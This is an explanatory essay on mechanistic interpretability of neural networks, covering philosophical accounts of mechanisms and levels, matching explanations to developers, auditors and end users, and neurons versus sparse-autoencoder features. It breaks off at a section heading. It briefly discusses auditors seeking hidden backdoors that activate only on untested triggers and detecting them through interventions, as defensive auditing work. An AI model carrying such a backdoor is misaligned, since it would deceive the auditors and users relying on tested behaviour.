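# Multilevel mechanistic explanations of AI systems for developers, auditors and end users

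## Mechanisms, levels and neural networks

A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of a system produce a behaviour, what each part does, and how they work together. Biologists use such explanations for how the heart pumps blood and how cells build proteins, and artificial intelligence researchers now try to explain neural networks in the same way. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it acquired in training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Even the people who built it often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to remedy this, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for working parts inside the network.

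Developers, auditors and end users all want mechanistic explanations of AI systems. Developers build and maintain a model and need to correct its errors. Auditors check the model independently or before its release. End users work with the model or are affected by its decisions. The parts of a neural network have smaller parts, so one behaviour can be explained at several levels of detail. This has raised the hope that a single line of research could serve all three groups. How far this hope is justified depends on what a mechanism is and what "level" means, questions that philosophers of science have studied for decades.

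### What a mechanism is

The current philosophical account of mechanisms grew out of studies of biology and neuroscience. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set of starting conditions to an end state. Entities are the things in a mechanism, and activities are what those things do. One of the paper's examples is a signal passing between two nerve cells. The sending cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell, changing that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation matters too, because the cells must be close together and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right speed. If the mechanism is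 drawn as A → B → C, the arrows represent the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next, so the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity.

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen proposed a slightly different definition in 2005: a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) includes both definitions, along with a minimal one that many philosophers have since adopted. The minimal definition requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon, meaning the behaviour to be explained. It drops the requirements that the behaviour be regular and that it serve a function, which makes it more useful for AI. When a language model invents a court case, the invention serves no function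 and may happen only occasionally, but the developer still wants to know what produced it.

A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines what counts as a part. Craver's *Levels* (2015) gives the example of a pool player. The muscles of the player's arm contribute to the shot, but the hair, though part of the player, does not. The arrangement of the parts also matters. Craver imagines someone reshaping the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The mass would stay the same, but the capacity to process information would be lost.

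### Parts that are mechanisms themselves

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, explain the eye one level at a time. As a whole, the eye turns light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. One level down, a lens inverts and focuses the light, and the retina converts it into nerve signals. The retina is part of the eye, but it can also be explained as a whole with its own parts. These include rods and cones, cells that change their electrical state according to the wavelength and intensity of the light. A rod can be explained in the same way. It contains a pigment called rhodopsin, which absorbs light and starts a chain of reactions that closes sodium channels and so changes the cell's voltage.

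On this account, one thing is at a lower level of mechanism than another if and only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. The definition is local, so it places the rod below the retina but does not determine whether a rod is at the same level as a heart valve. Craver and Bechtel also insist that levels are related by composition, not by cause and effect. The change in rhodopsin causes the rod's electrical signal, but it is a stage in the conversion of light into signals, not a cause of that conversion. In the same way, the activity of a network's parts makes up the network's processing and does not cause it.

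Scientists find components by experiment. They remove or suppress a part and see what the whole can no longer do, stimulate a part and observe the effect on the whole, or set the whole to a task and record which parts become active. Craver and Bechtel caution that a part whose removal stops the behaviour may be only a background condition for it. For example, cutting a radio's power cord silences the radio, although the cord plays no part in selecting the station.

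Machamer and colleagues observe that mechanistic explanation in each field "bottoms out" in parts that the field treats as unproblematic for its purposes. Molecular biologists, for example, stop at molecules and ions and rarely descend to quantum physics. Craver and Bechtel mention that investigators also stop when they lack the tools to go further. A biologist who stops at ions could ask a physicist for the rest, but when the tools are lacking, nobody yet knows the rest. In a neural network, the natural place to stop is arithmetic, since hardly anyone needs to know how a computer multiplies. An explanation may also stop far above arithmetic, at a part that nobody has managed to break down, and a reader who sees only the finished explanation may not be able to tell whether the investigators chose to stop there or could go no further.

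### Three senses of "level"

The word "level" doesn't always refer to part-whole levels. Craver's survey also covers levels of size, scientific fields, control and processing, and Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of "considerable danger of equivocation" between levels of mechanism and the rest. Three senses of the word come up often in writing about AI, and a pocket calculator can illustrate the differences between them.

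Levels of mechanism relate parts to wholes. The calculator contains a chip, the chip contains units that add digits, and those units contain transistors.

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that a system that processes information needs three kinds of analysis. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and the steps it follows. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, repeat Marr's example of an adding machine. The computational level covers the fact that it adds, and the algorithmic level covers whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. Addition is something the machine does, not one of its components. As Craver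 points out, all three analyses describe the same whole system, so Marr's levels are not levels of parts and wholes.

People tend to forget the "why" in Marr's computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate it with a group of brain cells that takes in signals for the velocity of the eye and produces signals for its position. The cells perform integration, the mathematical operation that adds up a changing quantity over time. It is the right operation because a change in position *is* the integral of velocity:

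position now − position before = ∫ velocity dt

No inspection of the cells alone would reveal this reason, since it lies in how eyes move.

Finally, levels of abstraction concern how much detail a description keeps. Machamer and colleagues give the example of the scheme DNA → RNA → protein, which leaves out nearly all the chemistry of how cells make proteins. They add that abstraction is different from scope. In some viruses the scheme is RNA → protein, which is just as abstract but applies to far fewer cases. Abstraction also doesn't depend on the size of the thing described. In the calculator example, someone can describe a single transistor very abstractly, as a switch, or describe the entire machine in great detail, transistor by transistor.

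Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply these distinctions to neural networks in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They call levels of abstraction, levels of physical organisation and Marr-style levels of explanation "orthogonal", meaning that a position on one scale does not fix a position on the others. They also criticise interpretability researchers for tending to choose a level of abstraction arbitrarily, often because an earlier study used it.

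### The parts of a neural network

The smallest unit that matters here is the neuron. An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. A common choice for f turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training sets the weights and the constant, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The activation is the number that comes out, and it changes with every input. The word also refers to all the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input.

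Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of earlier layers. In a network that classifies photographs, the starting condition is an image encoded as numbers. Early layers respond to edges and lines, later layers respond to more complex shapes, and the final layer produces a probability for each possible label. Language networks can be very large. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers set by training.

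Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what earlier layers have added. The model predicts the next token from the final list at the last token. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much each earlier token should count and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. In "Anna thanked Tom because she", a head might bring information about "Anna" to the position of "she". A typical transformer layer has many heads side by side, followed by a block of ordinary neurons.

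The philosophical terms fit this machinery fairly well. Neurons and heads are entities, their computations are activities, and the weights and the order of the layers provide the organisation. But a list of the parts that matter is only half an explanation. Vilas and colleagues find that many interpretability studies locate a component that affects some behaviour but never specify what the component does. They give factual recall as a case where this went wrong. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, which suggested that the way to change a fact was to edit those layers. Later work showed that locating a fact does not guarantee that it can be edited there. In the terms of Machamer and colleagues, the researchers had identified the entities but not their activities.

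### One system, several explanations

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Marcin Rabiza (2026) makes the most direct case for applying this framework to AI. Rabiza proposes that researchers treat a network as a hierarchy of nested mechanisms and explain it to different people at different levels. Developers would get the detailed lower levels, to look for errors and ways to improve performance. End users would get simplified descriptions of the higher levels. Rabiza suggests that adjusting the detail for each audience might also help companies comply with rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

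The proposal is attractive, but it conflates levels in a part-whole hierarchy with levels of abstraction. Rabiza concludes that multilevel hierarchies of mechanisms can supply explanations "at multiple levels of abstraction". Moving up a part-whole hierarchy does not by itself make an explanation simpler. An explanation of how a whole layer works can be far harder to follow than an explanation of one neuron, and someone has to decide what to leave out to simplify it. The hierarchy provides a choice of parts to explain, but it does not show which details a patient or a loan applicant can do without, or whether the shortened explanation is still true.

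Rabiza's own illustration shows the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that they could describe one layer of a small model in finer detail by using more features, which are patterns of activation that stand for recognisable properties. Using more features changes the level of abstraction at which the layer is described, but it does not show that the fine features are working parts of the coarse ones.

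There is little evidence so far that people benefit from explanations tailored in this way. Rabiza relies on a 2016 evaluation of LIME, a method that approximates a model's individual decisions with a few weighted features. He acknowledges that LIME is not mechanistic and that the evaluation used computer science graduates, so he asks for studies with several kinds of user.

### Are networks mechanisms at all?

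Some philosophers would object to the plan before it starts. Rabiza traces their objection to a standard of completeness in Craver's earlier work, on which a mechanistic explanation must specify every causally relevant part and operation, with no gaps or placeholders. A neural network seems to fail this at once. What researchers analyse is a mathematical specification, a collection of numbers with rules for combining them, and it leaves open what physical thing does the combining. On ordinary computers no separate physical object corresponds to a given neuron. The processor works through large tables of numbers, and the neuron is an entry in one of them. (Neuromorphic chips, which can give each neuron its own piece of hardware, are a rare exception.)

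The encyclopedia's list of things that are not mechanisms includes relations of mathematical necessity, because mathematical truths do not depend on how causes happen to be arranged in the world. A network's output follows by arithmetic from its weights and input, so an account of that arithmetic might resemble a proof more than the account of the eye.

Rabiza's reply to the charge of incompleteness borrows an idea from Piccinini and Craver's *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a functional analysis, which describes what the parts of a system do, is a "mechanism sketch" because it omits some of the structure that carries out those functions. Filling in that structure turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. On this view, an account of a network's neurons and layers is a sketch of what goes on in the machine that runs it. The sketch also constrains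 the machine, since any hardware that runs the network must reliably keep apart the states that the computation treats as different.

This does not yet answer the worry about proofs, since a more detailed proof is still a proof. Rabiza turns to Gualtiero Piccinini's view that computing systems are functional mechanisms even when they exist only on paper. A Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, has a tape and a device that moves along it, and their organised activities explain what it computes whether or not anyone builds one. Opponents may object that this assumes what it should show. AI allows a simpler answer, because the networks that people want explained run on real computers. When a researcher overwrites an activation halfway through a run and the output changes, one physical event has caused another, even though arithmetic describes the process very precisely.

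A mechanistic explanation need not be as complete as the objection requires. *Mechanisms in Science*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Craver and his co-authors, treats completeness as a matter of degree that depends on what a model is for, and denies that more detail always makes an explanation better. It also reports Lindley Darden's distinction between a mechanism *schema*, which leaves out detail that scientists can fill in, and a *sketch*, which has gaps that they cannot yet fill. Engineers know how chips multiply numbers, so an account of a neural network that skips the chips is, in that respect, only a schema. The serious gaps lie between the chips and the behaviour, and labelling every transistor would not fill them, because for most large models nobody can yet say which groups of neurons and attention heads do what, or how their work adds up to the behaviour.

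Rabiza does concede that network models lack the causal completeness that a full mechanistic explanation requires, and that physical detail sometimes matters, as when a large language model runs on a phone or a self-driving car has inadequate processing hardware. An explanation in terms of neurons and layers will typically miss faults that arise from running the software on a particular machine or from compiling the program into machine instructions. A developer needs another kind of investigation to find such faults.

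It also assumes that the network can be divided into parts with distinct functions. Rabiza admits that this assumption may fail. In some systems, each component's behaviour depends so heavily on its interactions with many others that no component has a stable role, and large networks may be like this. Decomposition would then work only for small subsystems or simplified models. For the rest, Rabiza points to methods that study the overall pattern of connections instead of the separate parts.

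## Matching the explanation to the person who asks

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate how likely applicants are to default on a loan. The network gives one applicant a risk value of 0.794, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant wants to know why, and so might the clerk who typed in the details, the manager responsible for the refusal, a regulator who suspects discrimination, and the engineer who maintains the network. An explanation of the same event that satisfies one of them could be useless to another. Rabiza holds that practical considerations and the interests of the people asking determine where a mechanistic explanation stops. This is plausible, but it leaves open how to choose the level of explanation that fits a person's interests.

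### Six roles and four questions

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Creators own or build the system. Operators enter data and receive the outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are affected by the decisions. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. In the bank, the clerk is an operator, the manager is an executor, the applicant is a decision-subject, and earlier borrowers are data-subjects.

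One person can hold several roles. Someone planning a drive with a phone app, for example, is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. In the medical case, the executor is open to debate, since the doctor acts on the system's advice but the patient has the final say about treatment.

People in these roles want different things, and some of their aims conflict. The applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may fear that an applicant who knows this will game the system. Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish the reasons for particular outputs from facts about the system's internal workings and training data. Creators and examiners need both. Executors mostly need the reasons, while data-subjects, who never see the outputs, need the facts about the system. Examiners investigating an old decision also need the same explanation that the system would have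 given at the time, which can be very resource-intensive to reproduce if the model has kept learning since.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses Marr's three kinds of analysis to match roles to questions. Operators ask *what* the system does, meaning what to enter and what comes out. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects ask *why* it does that, which for Zednik means asking which features of the world the output tracks, such as income or place of birth. Creators ask *how* the system gets from input to output, and sometimes *where* in the hardware this happens.

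Most people who ask for an explanation of an AI system don't need to look inside it. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A heatmap, which marks the pixels that most influenced a classification, would probably have highlighted the clouds. A commander deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network is responding to clouds, but doesn't need to know how its neurons detect them.

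Testing from the outside works well for a loan model, where a regulator can change the place of birth on a test application and see whether the score moves. It is less convincing for an auditor who suspects a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger nobody has thought to test. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) questions whether outside testing could ever be enough in that case. That auditor has as much reason as any creator to ask how the system works.

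Even creators rarely benefit from the raw numbers. Zednik imagines that the loan network has learned a category resembling "foolhardy", which combines many facts about an applicant. An engineer would learn more from finding that category than from reading the weights. He also describes a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched off the units that corresponded to trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. They also improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused visual flaws.

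Some methods answer a how-question without helping anyone to intervene. Zednik's example is a study by Hupkes and colleagues, who used one network to read the activations of another as it processed expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, a network that solves the innermost bracket first should represent −1, while one that works from left to right, flipping signs as it goes, should represent 6. The readings fitted the left-to-right strategy better. This gives an engineer a good idea of the method the network uses, but not of what to change to make it use another.

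### A procedure for choosing the level

What connects a person's question to a level is the contrast behind it. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that the relevant causes are the ones that make a difference to that contrast. Suppose someone asks why a model classifies images as it does. If they are comparing one image with similar images, the answer concerns features of the image. If they are comparing the model's behaviour on different datasets, it may concern how often each label occurs in the data. Each answer also identifies a different place to intervene. Together with the roles, this suggests a procedure:

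1. Name the person who is asking and their role in this particular case.
2. Name the decision they face and the options open to them.
3. State the exact phenomenon and its contrast: why this, rather than what?
4. Choose the least detailed level that could change the decision. Add detail only if the options still look equally good.

The refused applicant is deciding whether to contest the refusal, reapply later or go elsewhere. The phenomenon to explain is why the application was refused rather than approved, and the useful level of explanation covers income, debts and perhaps a mistyped date. A circuit diagram would not change what the applicant does. The engineer is deciding what to repair. If applicants born abroad get higher scores than otherwise identical applicants, the phenomenon to explain is that difference, and the engineer may have to find the learned category that causes it.

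How detailed an explanation is depends here on both which parts it describes (the level of mechanism) and how much it says about each part (the level of abstraction), so "least detailed" covers both choices. An engineer may need an explanation at the level of a single attention head and still want only a one-line description of it.

Sometimes the answer can't be found by examining the network. A score of 0.794 leads to a refusal only because the bank has rules for turning scores into decisions, and Tomsett and colleagues point out that senior employees set those rules. Yao puts explanations that place a model in its social setting in a separate category, "role-explanations". An applicant who asks why 0.794 is too high needs to see the lending policy, which mechanistic research won't provide.

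The procedure also assumes that people know their options. Researchers exploring a new model often don't, so the procedure, which is meant for choosing what to tell people, is a poor guide to what to investigate. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues that described certain blocks of neurons as a memory that stores keys and values. The paper recommended no particular action, but later researchers drew on it to develop methods for editing models. A researcher who had insisted on identifying a decision first would have had little reason to do the work.

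### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Orgad and colleagues turn a similar idea into a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide actions outside interpretability. An action here is a human decision that would have gone differently without the insight. They grade work by how concretely it specifies the action and how well it validates that the action helps. If a paper's only stated use is that its findings "could inform safety research", it scores low on both.

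Their checklist has six steps: researchers should define a problem, identify their audience, propose concrete actions, test those actions, use large models and realistic data in the tests, and evaluate the results. The work counts as a success only if it beats ordinary alternatives, holds up in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience explanations they can use.

The requirement to beat ordinary alternatives is the hardest to meet. On the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) often outperformed interpretability methods for steering language models. A correct explanation therefore may not be the best way to get the change a developer wants. Most research is also still far from meeting the standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer flag the work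 as insufficiently actionable.

When an explanation is meant to help people decide whether to trust or override a model, the obvious test is whether they decide better with it than without it. Orgad and colleagues report that earlier studies give no assurance that they do. They also treat understandability and faithfulness as independent properties. "Layers 7 and 9 interact" may be true but useless to a developer. An explanation that is understandable but false is more worrying, because it can change a decision just as easily as a true one. The fourth step of the procedure must therefore require that the explanation still be true at the chosen level of detail.

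### What a mechanistic account makes transparent

People who ask for transparency may want different things. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, with particular hardware and data.

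Any of these kinds of transparency can exist without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would find the fault by studying the algorithm or the code. The approximation method LIME can show a doctor the few symptoms that mattered most for a diagnosis. Creel counts this as functional transparency about that one decision, although the doctor learns nothing about how the diagnostic system is built.

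Creel classifies analysis by parts and their relations as structural, so a mechanistic account first supplies a structural analysis. In a neural network, this can leave the learned algorithm unknown. A researcher with the weights and an input image can trace every neuron's response, at least in a smaller network, and still not know why the network classifies the image correctly or how much each neuron contributes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm from the structure, and an account that identifies activities as well as parts provides some of both.

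A mechanistic explanation provides only partial run transparency. Recorded activations show how the network processed one input, but they don't show a hardware fault or the origin of the training data. In 2015 Google researchers repeatedly adjusted random noise towards whatever a network would classify as a dumbbell. The resulting dumbbells had arms attached, and the researchers suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. For the developer, the useful explanation was the one about the training pictures. According to Creel, researchers usually deal with such problems by retraining on better pictures, because it is hard to work out which neurons to alter.

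In 2017, Derek Doran, Sarah Schulz and Tarek Besold drew another distinction, which Rabiza takes up, between interpretable and comprehensible systems. A system is interpretable if its users can study mathematically how it turns inputs into outputs. It is comprehensible if it also produces words or other symbols from which users can work out the reasons for an output. A mechanistic account contributes to interpretability, but even an accurate circuit diagram does not help a loan applicant understand a decision. Making the system comprehensible also requires translating the account, and how well the translation works depends on what the reader already knows.

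### Low levels for developers, high levels for users?

Rabiza's advice to give developers the lower levels and end users the higher ones is a common rule. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) points out that schemes of this kind confuse how much people know with what they need. Developers probably do need debugging tools that work on individual cases and features, but an auditor may want the same detail without having the same expertise.

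There are exceptions in both directions. The developer with the dumbbells needed to know about the training photographs, which is an explanation far removed from neurons. A clerk may need a very small detail, such as the fact that a wrongly formatted date of birth raised the score. Zednik even gives data-subjects a reason to ask about hardware. Countries regulate stored data differently, so people may want to know which country the machine holding their records is in. Anyone can understand the answer, even though hardware is the lowest level of the system.

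Matching an explanation to the person who asks is useful mainly for choosing its wording. A person's expertise determines which terms an explanation can use and is some guide to which decisions they are likely to face. Orgad and colleagues, for example, match auditors and policymakers with summaries of the whole system. That seems right for a policymaker drafting rules for all lenders, but an auditor investigating one suspicious loan refusal will need more than a summary.

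### Is there a right level?

A philosopher could object that this doesn't settle what makes one level better than another as an explanation. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that mechanists have not answered that question. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter when it receives some. The textbook explanation refers to receptors, channels and ions, but she constructs bad explanations that fit the mechanists' basic definition equally well. One divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes state and so changes the next. Another describes every atom. Both report real causes, but she calls the first a carving error and the second a zooming error.

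The standards that mechanists have proposed don't exclude the quarter-cells. Craver's best-known test counts a part as a component if changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and activating the whole can change the part. Quarter-cells pass this test because disturbing any quarter can change the cell's output, and stimulating the cell makes every quarter respond. Requiring components to have stable properties doesn't exclude them either, because the relevant properties of a quarter-cell are about as stable as the behaviour they help to explain. Mechanists could say that components are whatever scientists treat as components, but Franklin-Hall replies that this only describes what scientists do.

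It is easy to explain a neural network in a way that is true and mechanistic in form but helps hardly anyone. For example, someone could divide GPT-3's 96 layers into four blocks of 24 and explain its answers by saying that each block changes the input to the next.

Franklin-Hall also raises what she calls the stop problem. Mechanists think opening the black box improves an explanation, yet they usually recommend stopping one level down. If going down one level helps, why not continue to the atoms? Her imagined opponent, the fundamentalist, says scientists stop early only because human minds are too weak to grasp the full explanation.

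A decision-based rule solves the stop problem clearly, because the explanation stops when more detail could no longer change the decision. This reason for stopping is practical, which is probably enough for developers, but the fundamentalist can accept it and still insist that the atomic account explains more.

The rule is less helpful for carving, the choice of how to divide a model into parts. For a developer who wants to stop a model from inventing court cases, blocks of 24 layers are bad parts, since changing a whole block would disturb much else. For an engineer who has to spread the model over four chips, they may be the right parts. The decision therefore helps to choose between carvings, but only relative to a purpose. Franklin-Hall was looking for a principle that explains why some parts are better in science generally. Where two carvings support the same decision equally well, the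 rule offers no way to choose. It also can't show that either carving is true, which takes experiments on the network.

### Serving several audiences at once

Preparing a separate explanation for everyone who might ask would take a lot of work, so some researchers have designed packages with several levels. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) describes an "explanation object", a single bundle of information from which each recipient takes what they need. Preece, Tomsett and others had proposed the idea the year before. The first layer, traceability, links the explanation to the model's internal states. The second, justification, relates input features to the output in meaningful terms. The third, assurance, refers to the policies or background knowledge that would give a recipient confidence in the system.

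The paper's example is a military system that monitors a marketplace through security cameras and detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. Sound recordings then reveal rhythmic chanting, and the supposed violence turns out to be a local dance. Traceability would identify the movements that looked violent, justification would support the conclusion that this is a dance, and assurance would show that someone had considered both the harmless and the aggressive reading. But the paper acknowledges that recognising the dance may require a person with local knowledge. In that case, the most important step in the reasoning corresponds to no internal state of the model, and the link between the layers breaks. The paper reports no test with users.

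Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, present a framework for explaining BDI agents, which are programs written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The framework turns a log of what the agent did into a story at one of three levels. The implementation level serves developers and uses the terms of the programming language. The design level serves designers and uses beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level serves end users and uses the terms of the task. Mapping functions build the events of a higher level from those of a lower one, and at each level another function links an event to its causes. At the design level, for example, a new goal causes a new intention, which causes an action.

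These levels of abstraction describe the same run of the same agent in more or less technical terms. The explanation object's layers, by contrast, cover different subjects, since the first concerns the model's internals and the third may concern a policy that is nowhere in the model. The BDI design has clearer links between levels because a programmer put them there. An agent's "belief" is an entry labelled as a belief in the programming language. Nobody labelled the activations of a neural network, so researchers would have to discover both the higher-level events and how the activations map to them. Yan and colleagues suggest extending the framework to agents based on language models, but logs of such an agent's messages and actions would not show what went on inside the model. Even for BDI agents, their prototype covers only the implementation and design levels, and they leave the end-user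 level to future work.

Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, give lay people more attention. Their three levels are stages in producing an explanation. The first derives it from the model and from knowledge of the field, the second lets users help shape it, and the third uses a language model to put it into everyday words. The first level is meant to keep the explanation faithful to the model. This is risky if nobody checks again at the end, because a fluent rewording can introduce errors that the applicant cannot notice.

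All of these designs still require asking what each person is trying to decide. The table shows the procedure applied to the main audiences.

| Audience | Decision | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to change in the model or its training data | The largest part, or the group of training examples, that can be changed without disturbing much else | The change corrects the error, spares other abilities and beats prompting or fine-tuning |
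| Operator, such as a bank clerk | Whether to correct an entry and run the system again | Single input fields | Correcting the field changes the output |
| Executor, such as a doctor or loan manager | Whether to follow or override the output | Features that matter in the field, such as symptoms or income | People decide better with the explanation than without it |
| Auditor checking for discrimination | Whether to approve the model or demand changes | Inputs and outputs across many cases | Scores shift when only the suspect attribute, or a stand-in for it, changes |
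| Auditor looking for a backdoor | Whether to allow release | Internal parts, in as much detail as the suspicion requires | Interventions on those parts switch the behaviour on and off |
| Decision-subject, such as a loan applicant | Whether to contest, reapply or go elsewhere | Facts about the applicant, plus the policy that turns scores into decisions | Changing the stated facts would have changed the decision |
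| Data-subject | Whether to ask for deletion of their data | Training data and place of storage | Storage records, and a comparison with a model retrained without the data |

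## Choosing the parts: neurons or learned features

Suppose the bank's loan network contains a neuron that responds both to missed payments and to a foreign place of birth. An engineer traces a refusal to this neuron and correctly reports that it raised the applicant's risk score. An auditor still can't tell whether the score rose because of the missed payments or the birthplace. Rewriting the report for a less technical reader won't supply the missing distinction. Every higher-level account of a network groups, names or omits lower-level parts, so it inherits their ambiguities.

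Neurons are built into the network. The main alternative is features, which are patterns of activation that usually spread over many neurons. Researchers have to train a second network to find them. From about 2023 much of the field preferred features, but in autumn 2026 several researchers argued for going back to neurons, and the dispute is still open.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023, a project at OpenAI tried to explain a language model's neurons automatically. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons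 interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across a layer's neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network with more features than neurons could represent each feature with one of these directions, and the features would interfere only slightly as long as few were active at once. For example, hardly any text is about both Hebrew grammar and DNA, so features for the two could share neurons with little interference. Each neuron would then take part in many features, and it would be hard to learn much about any of them from that neuron's activation alone.

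The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron can respond to several features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons, and the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. The two patterns are at right angles, so the layer isn't using superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features. Showing that networks don't use superposition would therefore not show that neurons are the right parts.

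Some older networks seem to fit this description. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

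A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the neurons that share them. It works like this:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer. Each record x is a list of n numbers.
2. Turn x into a longer list f₁, …, fₘ, where m is much larger than n. Each number is the strength of one feature, and most should be zero.
3. Rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, usually plus a constant.
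4. Adjust the autoencoder to reduce its loss, and repeat over many records.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the loss in its standard form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder should give up to reduce that total. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless.

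Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 3, and the autoencoder has a direction of length one along each neuron and a diagonal of length one that raises both equally. It can rebuild the activation from the two single-neuron directions, with a strength of 3 each and a penalty of 6λ, or from the diagonal alone, with a strength of about 4.24 and a penalty of about 4.24λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the diagonal because its penalty is lower. If the two neurons often rise together because the text is in Hebrew, the diagonal becomes a Hebrew feature.

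Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The loss does not reward features for making sense to people. Researchers have found empirically that sparse features tend to be meaningful, but they have to check this each time.

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Anthropic's short summary of the study, *decomposing language models into understandable components*, mentions features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater scored samples of neurons and features on a 14-point rubric for how clearly and consistently they could be interpreted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis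 about it, while the median feature scored 12.

The result from the one-layer toy model also held in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024, compares 100 random features with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and finds the features significantly more interpretable on average. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

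A drawback of learned features is that they never reconstruct the activations exactly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the output of the best autoencoders of that time usually left a language model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the loss on a linear scale, which hid this by making a serious decline look small. An explanation in terms of features, however readable they are, omits whatever the model does with the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

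The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers two newer variants, transcoders and crosscoders, which extend the method across layers. A transcoder learns features that imitate the computation a layer performs, and a crosscoder learns features that several layers share.

### More features, finer grain

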